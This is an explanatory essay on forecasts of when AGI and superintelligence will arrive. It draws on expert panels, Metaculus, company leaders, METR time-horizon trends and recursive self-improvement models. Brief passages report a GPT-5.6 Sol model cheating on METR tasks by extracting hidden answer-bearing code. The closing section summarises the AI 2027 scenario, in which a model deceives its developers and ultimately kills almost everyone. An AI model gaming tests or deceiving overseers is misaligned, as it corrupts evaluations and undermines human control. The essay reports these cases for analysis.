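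The drawback is that each answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think colleagues will take five years to admit it. Being able to score the answers is also a weak argument for this approach here. The institute planned to run LEAP for three years, so there may be no panel to vote in 2050, or prize for having predicted the result.

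This type of question led to an error in the first published results. In Wave 1 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The experts forecast, on average, that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

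Two readers pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would vote for it if it happened and 15% if it didn't. The expected share of votes is then

$$0.2\times 90\%+0.8\times 15\%=30\%$$

although the panelist's probability of rapid progress is only 20%. The best answer even depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the squared error, so the panelist should answer 30%. If it penalised the plain size of the error, the panelist should answer 15%, the share that they think most likely.

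In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the answers themselves, because at least one superforecaster had read the question as asking for a probability. Others may well have done the same, since the question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages. The scenarios also gave no matching option to panelists who expected a real standstill. Murphy and colleagues described slow progress as a plateau close to current abilities, but that scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

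The institute fairly replied that its main findings rest on several pieces of evidence. But the 23% was its most direct evidence that the panel doubts company leaders' dates, and it is now unclear exactly what that figure measures. The AGI question in Wave 8 is clearer because its answer is a probability, although it is the probability that more than half the panel will agree in a vote.

### Metaculus

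Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. On a question about a date, each user enters a probability distribution and can change it at any time. The site combines these into a Community Prediction, giving recent forecasts more weight. It also has a group of professional forecasters, who are more accurate than the community according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The AGI dates usually quoted from Metaculus are Community Predictions.

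The best known of them is the answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A market with the same title on another site, Manifold, copies the criteria. A single unified system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to tell it from a person. Longterm Wiki lists three further requirements: robotic abilities, a high score on MMLU (a set of exam questions in many subjects) and a high score on APPS (a set of programming problems). The system also has to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system that a company keeps secret, or that nobody has put through the tests, would not count, so the official date could fall well after the ability exists.

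In 2020 the forecasting community's median estimate put AGI about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By February 2025 the median was April 2030, but by October it had moved later, to June 2033. In February 2026 the community gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, when a child born in 2026 will be 3, and a 50% chance by 2033, when that child will be 7.

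Forecasts for weakly general AI, a less demanding target, also moved later. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user called Anthony posted in 2020, had a community median of 11 December 2026 in December 2024 and 17 October 2027 in late October 2025. The expected date moved about ten months later over roughly ten months, so forecasters still expected weakly general AI in about two years.

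80,000 Hours objects that the definition of general AI is both too strict and too loose. Because robotics lags behind, AI might not meet the robotic requirement until long after it can do office jobs or help with research. But the definition doesn't require a system to work independently for long periods or have original scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

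The Metaculus median is 17 years earlier than LEAP's, or about 24 years earlier without LEAP's assumption that AGI arrives by 2100. The robotic requirement should make the Metaculus date later, since LEAP's question covers only non-physical work. Metaculus's other tests may be much easier than beating professionals in every occupation, or its users may be more optimistic about AI. 80,000 Hours suspects that the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

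Two groups with good forecasting records have forecast when AGI will arrive, using the Metaculus definition. In 2022, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Their shared definition can't explain the gap of almost two decades. The launch of ChatGPT between the two forecasts probably explains some of it. The rest must come from differences between the forecasters, and it is hard to tell whether Samotsvety's members knew more or had taken up AI because they already expected a lot from it.

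Another Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. In October 2025 the median of 332 forecasters was about 33 months, and the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 9 months to just over 11 years. AI Impacts' respondents were far more cautious. Their median probability for a two-year gap was 10%, even though their question started from a much more capable machine.

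Medians from separate Metaculus questions can't simply be added together to date superintelligence. Adding the median delay of 33 months to the October 2027 median for weakly general AI gives the middle of 2030, three years before the community expects the first general AI. The community never forecast that 2030 date. The long upper tail of the delay would normally make the median date for superintelligence later than the sum, and only about a fifth as many people answered the delay question as answered the questions about weakly general and general AI. A system might also count as superintelligent while failing the robotic requirement for general AI.

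### Company leaders

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said in a Wall Street Journal profile that AGI, by which he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away, which would mean 2028 or 2029. One test he proposes, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), is to train a system on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead gives the cutoff as 1901 and the target as Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

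Either version is much harder than outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile, since hardly any physicist of that rank could have done what Einstein did. Hassabis gives an earlier date for this harder target, so he expects much faster progress than the median LEAP expert does.

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could still be five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. The later end of his range came six years closer in ten months, partly because of progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps and use other software. In an April interview he had said that AI still needed to keep learning from experience, remember better and reason without failing on simple problems. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he used some of his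 urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. He may well believe his dates, but this gives him a reason to state them strongly.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in December 2024 that the probability of AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 was about 100%.

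Only Musk gave a probability. When Hassabis says two to three years, he could mean that AGI has an even chance of arriving by then, or that this is when it is most likely to arrive. The most likely date can be much earlier than the even-chance date if there is a real chance of long delays. His statement is therefore difficult to compare with a LEAP or Metaculus median, and readers can't work out from it how likely he thinks it is that AGI still won't exist in 2040.

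Company leaders, like the researchers they employ, see unreleased systems but have money at stake. 80,000 Hours notes that people who doubt AI also seldom end up running AI companies. These are good reasons to discount leaders' forecasts, though perhaps not by much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over the past 18 months company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while most other groups expected too little progress.

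### The public

LEAP's public members are more engaged than typical Americans. Most had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, which pays them $8 a survey and weights their answers to match the population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. They still expect less of AI than the experts do. In the first three waves, the public's median forecast was that AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the experts' was 18%. The public gave AI a 22% chance of mattering at least as much as the printing press by 2040, and the experts gave 32%.

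The public's average on Silver's scale has also changed less, rising from 7.18 to 7.25 between Waves 1 and 8. In Wave 8, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

The most useful answers for estimating a date are about METR's time horizon, which measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete take a human expert. When Wave 8 began, the best model could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Panelists forecast the longest horizon at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the year in which a model would first reach eight hours. The median answers to these two questions imply how fast each group expects the horizon to grow.

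| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 3.2 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7.8 years |

The three groups almost agreed about 2026 but differed about what would follow. The public's answers imply that the horizon will double in eight months this year and then take nearly eight years to double again. Experts and superforecasters also implied a sharp slowdown, though a smaller one. Many panelists may have had a specific obstacle in mind, but the doubling times come from the medians of two separate questions, and few people would work them out before answering. They may have just picked a year that felt distant enough for a machine that can do a full day's work.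 On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

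## Forecasting from measured trends in AI capability

The panelists predicted the next values of METR's time horizon. A forecaster can also extend the past trend to estimate when an event will happen. This requires a measured quantity, an assumption about how it will grow, and the level at which the event counts as having happened. METR's tests provide the quantity and some evidence about its growth. Nobody has measured the level, and changing the growth assumption can move the estimated date by decades.

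### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in units of human work. METR now uses 228 tasks to measure it, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

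To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates. This affects the long tasks most, since people have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

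An AI model then attempts every task several times. METR assumes that its success rate falls with task length along an S-shaped curve:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. The 50% horizon is $h$ itself, and setting $p$ to 80% gives

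$$t_{80}=h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If $\beta$ is 1, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon is 3 hours.

The fitted curve is defined by only two numbers, so failures on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. In a March 2026 analysis, METR counted every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results lowered this headline figure because they made the fitted curve steeper.

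A three-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of a task, not to how long an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon describes success across many tasks, and the success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

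### The latest figures and doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

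The first four rows come from the larger task set that METR released in January 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In March, METR corrected a fitting error that had raised recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, which means that it doubles in about the same time whatever its length. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's January figures give 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

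Some of the faster growth might come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached a horizon of about 40 minutes. But growth didn't slow after that. The horizon doubled three times in about a year from o1 to Opus 4.5, or once every four months, so the easy stretch can't explain the recent pace.

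METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

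Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the team added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

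### From three hours to a working year

The 80% horizon is the better starting point for an extrapolation, because the main forecasts of automated coding use it and because the best models' 50% horizons are close to or beyond what METR can measure. The starting point here is the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Mythos model. A working year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings between them is

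$$\log_2\frac{2000}{3.1}\approx 9.3$$

At four months each, these take about 37 months, and at seven months each about 65. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the figure, gives these dates:

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings | Every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 5.8 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
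| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | September 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2029 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

A child born in 2026 will turn 3 in 2029 and 5 in 2031, the two main years. Errors in the starting point have little effect on the dates. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts Mythos's 80% horizon at 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would bring every date in the table forward by less than three months. Raising the target from one year to three delays the dates by 6 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by 11 if it doubles every seven.

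The dates move much more if the doubling time itself changes. Suppose the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$T=d\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after 25 months, in June 2028. That is a year earlier than if every doubling took four months. The horizon reaches three working years about two months later. An endless series of these shrinking doublings adds up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in early 2031. METR's data can't yet rule out either possibility.

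### Forecasting the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Its forecasts now come from a computer model with three stages. The first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other two stages cover the progress from there to superintelligence.

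In the first stage of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster extends METR's trend, as in the calculation above, and guesses which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. The model then adjusts the trend for three possibilities. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow as companies run short of chips, energy or investment, which would slow the trend. AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. Doublings may also become easier at longer horizons, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never reach.

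To combine these, the model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upward for better algorithms. The assumed horizon determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the simulation calculates when a company will have that much. The forecasters enter a range for each uncertain quantity and run the simulation many times with different values, which gives a distribution of dates. They then adjust the result by judgement. In December 2025, the median from Eli Lifland's inputs was late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

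| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | August range, 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The December forecasts were three to five years later than those of the project's previous model, which had given medians of 2027 to 2028 for a similar milestone. Most of the change came from better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and little came from new evidence about AI.

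*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the dates then moved earlier. METR's new task set showed faster growth, and newly tested models continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered from three years to one the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple extrapolation from 3.1 hours, his faster doubling time moves the date about 16 months earlier, and his lower target moves it about another 6. Measurements of AI therefore account for most of the change, but a good part comes from one forecaster's reaction to using a new model.

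By August the team wanted a method that depended less on the horizon. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had suggested that METR might be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times more productive before it can tell whether a horizon exceeds 200 hours. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so they assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $u_0$ today, the gain doubles every $d$ months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to $u_{AC}$, the wait is

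$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. His overall median is six months earlier, partly because the full model also includes AI speeding up research.

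The uplift method depends much less on guessing the right threshold. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. But today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

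The doubling time also depends largely on figures that Anthropic's employees reported, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration doesn't distort the trend unless it has been growing. That is true, but it could easily have grown as excitement about coding agents rose. A doubling time of 10 months would put the Automated Coder in early 2030.

The third method extrapolates revenue. The project's rough version from December 2025 put leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The project acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI. Revenue has the advantage of reflecting what customers will pay for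 outside test conditions, but hype or cheap financing can also increase spending on AI.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. Each forecaster sets the uncertain values for all three methods and decides how much weight to give each method, so a general expectation of fast progress can influence every result. The August forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out delays from regulation or a deliberate pause. The team moved its dates earlier again in November, which Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a step in the right direction.

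The forecasters still differ greatly about how late an Automated Coder could arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that one will exist by the time a child born in 2026 is 4, while Lifland doesn't reach 90% until the child is 44. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, has a median of January 2029 and reaches 90% in 2050, when the child turns 24.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can depend less on METR's tasks by combining many tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into a single scale. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

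The points have no natural unit, so forecasters convert them into time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That implies a doubling every 4.3 months, which matches METR's trend since 2023, partly because the rule was derived from models that have both scores. By this conversion, an 80% horizon of one working year corresponds to a score about 47 points above that of Mythos. Models would reach it in the second half of 2029, if the rule still holds at horizons nobody has measured.

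A single score can hide differences that matter for a particular forecast. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and the mathematics version, but it scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The software score is more relevant to forecasting the Automated Coder.

Anthropic keeps a similar index of its own models. Naam writes that METR studied the company from the inside, found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, doubling times may already be shrinking. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Also, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence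 in METR's report.

### Which horizon would be enough

The weakest part of a horizon forecast is the choice of endpoint. Lifland and colleagues concede that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. Of two forecasters behind *AI 2027*, one had chosen a month and a half and the other ten years. Those values are more than six doublings apart, which is about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

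One problem is that nobody has defined what a very long task would be. In January 2026 METR published a list of the measure's limits by one of its inventors, who notes that a three-year horizon could describe an AI that can replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback, or one that can do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve working with a person over several exchanges, so the data can't be used to tell which description is right. Some work is also worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, but METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon.

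Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the measure gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks don't involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and he considers the human sample too small and too biased to give reliable task times. METR agrees about the tasks. On the timings, the measure's inventor replies that task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't show what an AI at a given point on the trend can do at work.

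Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research, and a 2025 Claude model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An Automated Coder could therefore exist years before AI that does every task better than people, unless the coder speeds up progress on other tasks.

### The shape of the curve

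A computational physicist who examined the code behind *AI 2027* found that its dates depended heavily on an assumed curve. *AI 2027* gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon is faster than the last. The physicist showed that two such curves could both fit METR's data closely, even though one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The simulations also started every run from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's error bars were wide. The physicist later added that METR's plain exponential had held up for most of a year, while the faster curve had not.

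The formula for $T$ also shows that if each doubling takes less time than the last, a large error in estimating what AI can do today changes the forecast date only slightly. Suppose the true starting horizon is ten times shorter than METR's figure. With constant four-month doublings, the horizon would reach a working year 13 months later. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only about four months.

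Lifland accepted some of these criticisms, and the project replaced the model in December 2025, but it still expects doublings to become easier. If AI ever beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, so the trend must eventually bend upwards, though the bend could come at a horizon of a day or a century. METR's inventor calls this a good argument, but points out that hardly any data show how fast the change would happen. In the new model, changing only the number that controls this speed can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

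The team's best answer to the critic is the coding uplift method, which depends much less on the shape of the curve. It still produces early dates, which is some evidence that the assumed acceleration isn't the only reason the forecast dates are early.

### Shorter horizons in real work

Naam's criticism is about the data. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly success rates for its AI on researchers' real tasks of different lengths, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. From these Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI was using. Estimates from the Epoch index are still 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and 41 times as long as the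 Google figure.

Naam attributes the gap to tests that favour tasks with clear answers, whereas real research is messy. METR also bases its task times on people who are skilled but new to each task, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would account for much of the gap, but not all of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall when she gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

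The forecasters had expected some gap, as Naam acknowledges. This is one reason they require a horizon of a year or more for an Automated Coder, even though programmers spend most of their time on much shorter tasks. A constant gap also delays the forecast milestones by less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at the recent pace. An AI that reliably does only 16-minute tasks can still save an engineer a lot of time, so Naam's figures are compatible with Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles coding speed.

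A gap that keeps widening would be much more damaging, and Naam argues that this is happening. The 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. The data covers only five months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But it measures the tasks that AI must do to automate AI research, so it deserves more weight than another benchmark result.

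A time horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 12.9 times to reach a working year. That would happen in early 2031 if it doubled every four months and in 2034 if it doubled every seven. If real-world horizons double only once a year, it would happen in 2039, when a child born in 2026 will be 13. These dates are probably too late for the Automated Coder, because a year of work timed on experienced staff is a harder target than a year on METR's scale, and Naam's data already include much of the messiness that the high target was meant to allow for.

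## From AI that does AI research to superintelligence

An Automated Coder would write all of a company's code, but someone would still have to decide which experiments to run. Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume that AI will make those decisions too, and that each improved AI will speed up the development of the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. AI Impacts' respondents rate a modern version of this argument about as likely to be right as wrong. The argument can fail if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

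### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with a standard economic model of innovation. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level. Measured by the cost of matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, $A$ rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months.

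A higher $A$ affects further research in two ways. Researchers have already used the easier ideas, so the next ones take more work. But they can also train more capable AI, which helps them look. The strength of the whole loop is

$$E=s+c\,r$$

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If $A$ rises by 1%, AI capability rises by $c$ percent. If capability rises by 1%, researchers make $r$ percent more improvement a year. The term $s$ is the direct percentage change in yearly improvement when $A$ rises by 1%, leaving out any extra help from AI. For all three terms, the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same.

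If $E$ is above 1, a 1% rise in $A$ increases yearly improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. If $E$ is below 1, the growth rate falls. If $E$ stays constant, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-E}$ times as long as the one before.

Suppose that $s$ and $c$ are both 0.5 and that the first doubling takes nine months. If AI is very useful in research, with $r$ at 1.4, then $E$ is 1.2. If $r$ is only 0.6, $E$ is 0.8.

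| Case | $E$ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1.2 | 9 months | 5.2 months | 2.6 months | 4.3 years |
| Balanced | 1.0 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Fading | 0.8 | 9 months | 15.7 months | 31 months | 15.1 years |

Ten doublings make training about a thousand times as efficient. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take just under six years, so something must change $E$ before then. In the fading case, AI still helps and progress continues, but keeping the original pace would take ever more researchers or chips.

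Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research is currently in the fading case. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% per point compounds to slightly more than a threefold gain in a year, and 15% to sevenfold. The estimate is very rough, and the 9% has been rising. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

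$E$ does not have to stay constant either. AI might design experiments ten times as fast, but if the company has no extra chips to run them on, most will have to wait. Good training data could run short, or AI could keep improving at tasks that a computer can score but not at those that need judgement. Any of these would reduce $r$ or $c$, so a company could automate all its research and still not get an explosion.

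Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder:

$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and review, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

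In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing $R$, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is sustaining itself. The loop can also run between companies. Suppose two companies each have an $R$ of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have an $R$ of 1.1. Burtsev also finds that, however much a company spends, a gain can multiply by no more than $R$ in the time it takes to develop a new model and put it to work on research.

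### Research judgement and the last steps

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* treats research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, as separate from coding. The model's second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The length of this stage depends mainly on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated and how fast it improves after that. The project estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to expert human performance on other measures.

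Computing power matters more as coding gets faster. Once AI can write the code for any experiment almost instantly, the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. Further gains in coding speed then help less and less, while better research taste helps more because the company learns more from each experiment.

The third stage runs from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. It passes through what the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, an AI must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. The model simulates research ability and converts it into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for these last milestones are much less reliable than its dates for automated coding.

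With Eli Lifland's median inputs, better research taste alone would not produce an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings did get faster in 38% of the simulations. More chips and better coding also help, so the path to superintelligence takes only months in some runs, while in others the feedback loop weakens until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025, after adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would come within three years.

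The project's *AI 2027* scenario describes one of the fast paths. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its best models mainly for its own research. They automate coding early in 2027 and the rest of AI research by the autumn, and the company has superintelligence around the end of the year. China has meanwhile stolen one of the models, so OpenBrain is reluctant to stop when its staff find signs that the newest model is deceiving them. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain goes back to models that people can monitor, and humans stay in control.

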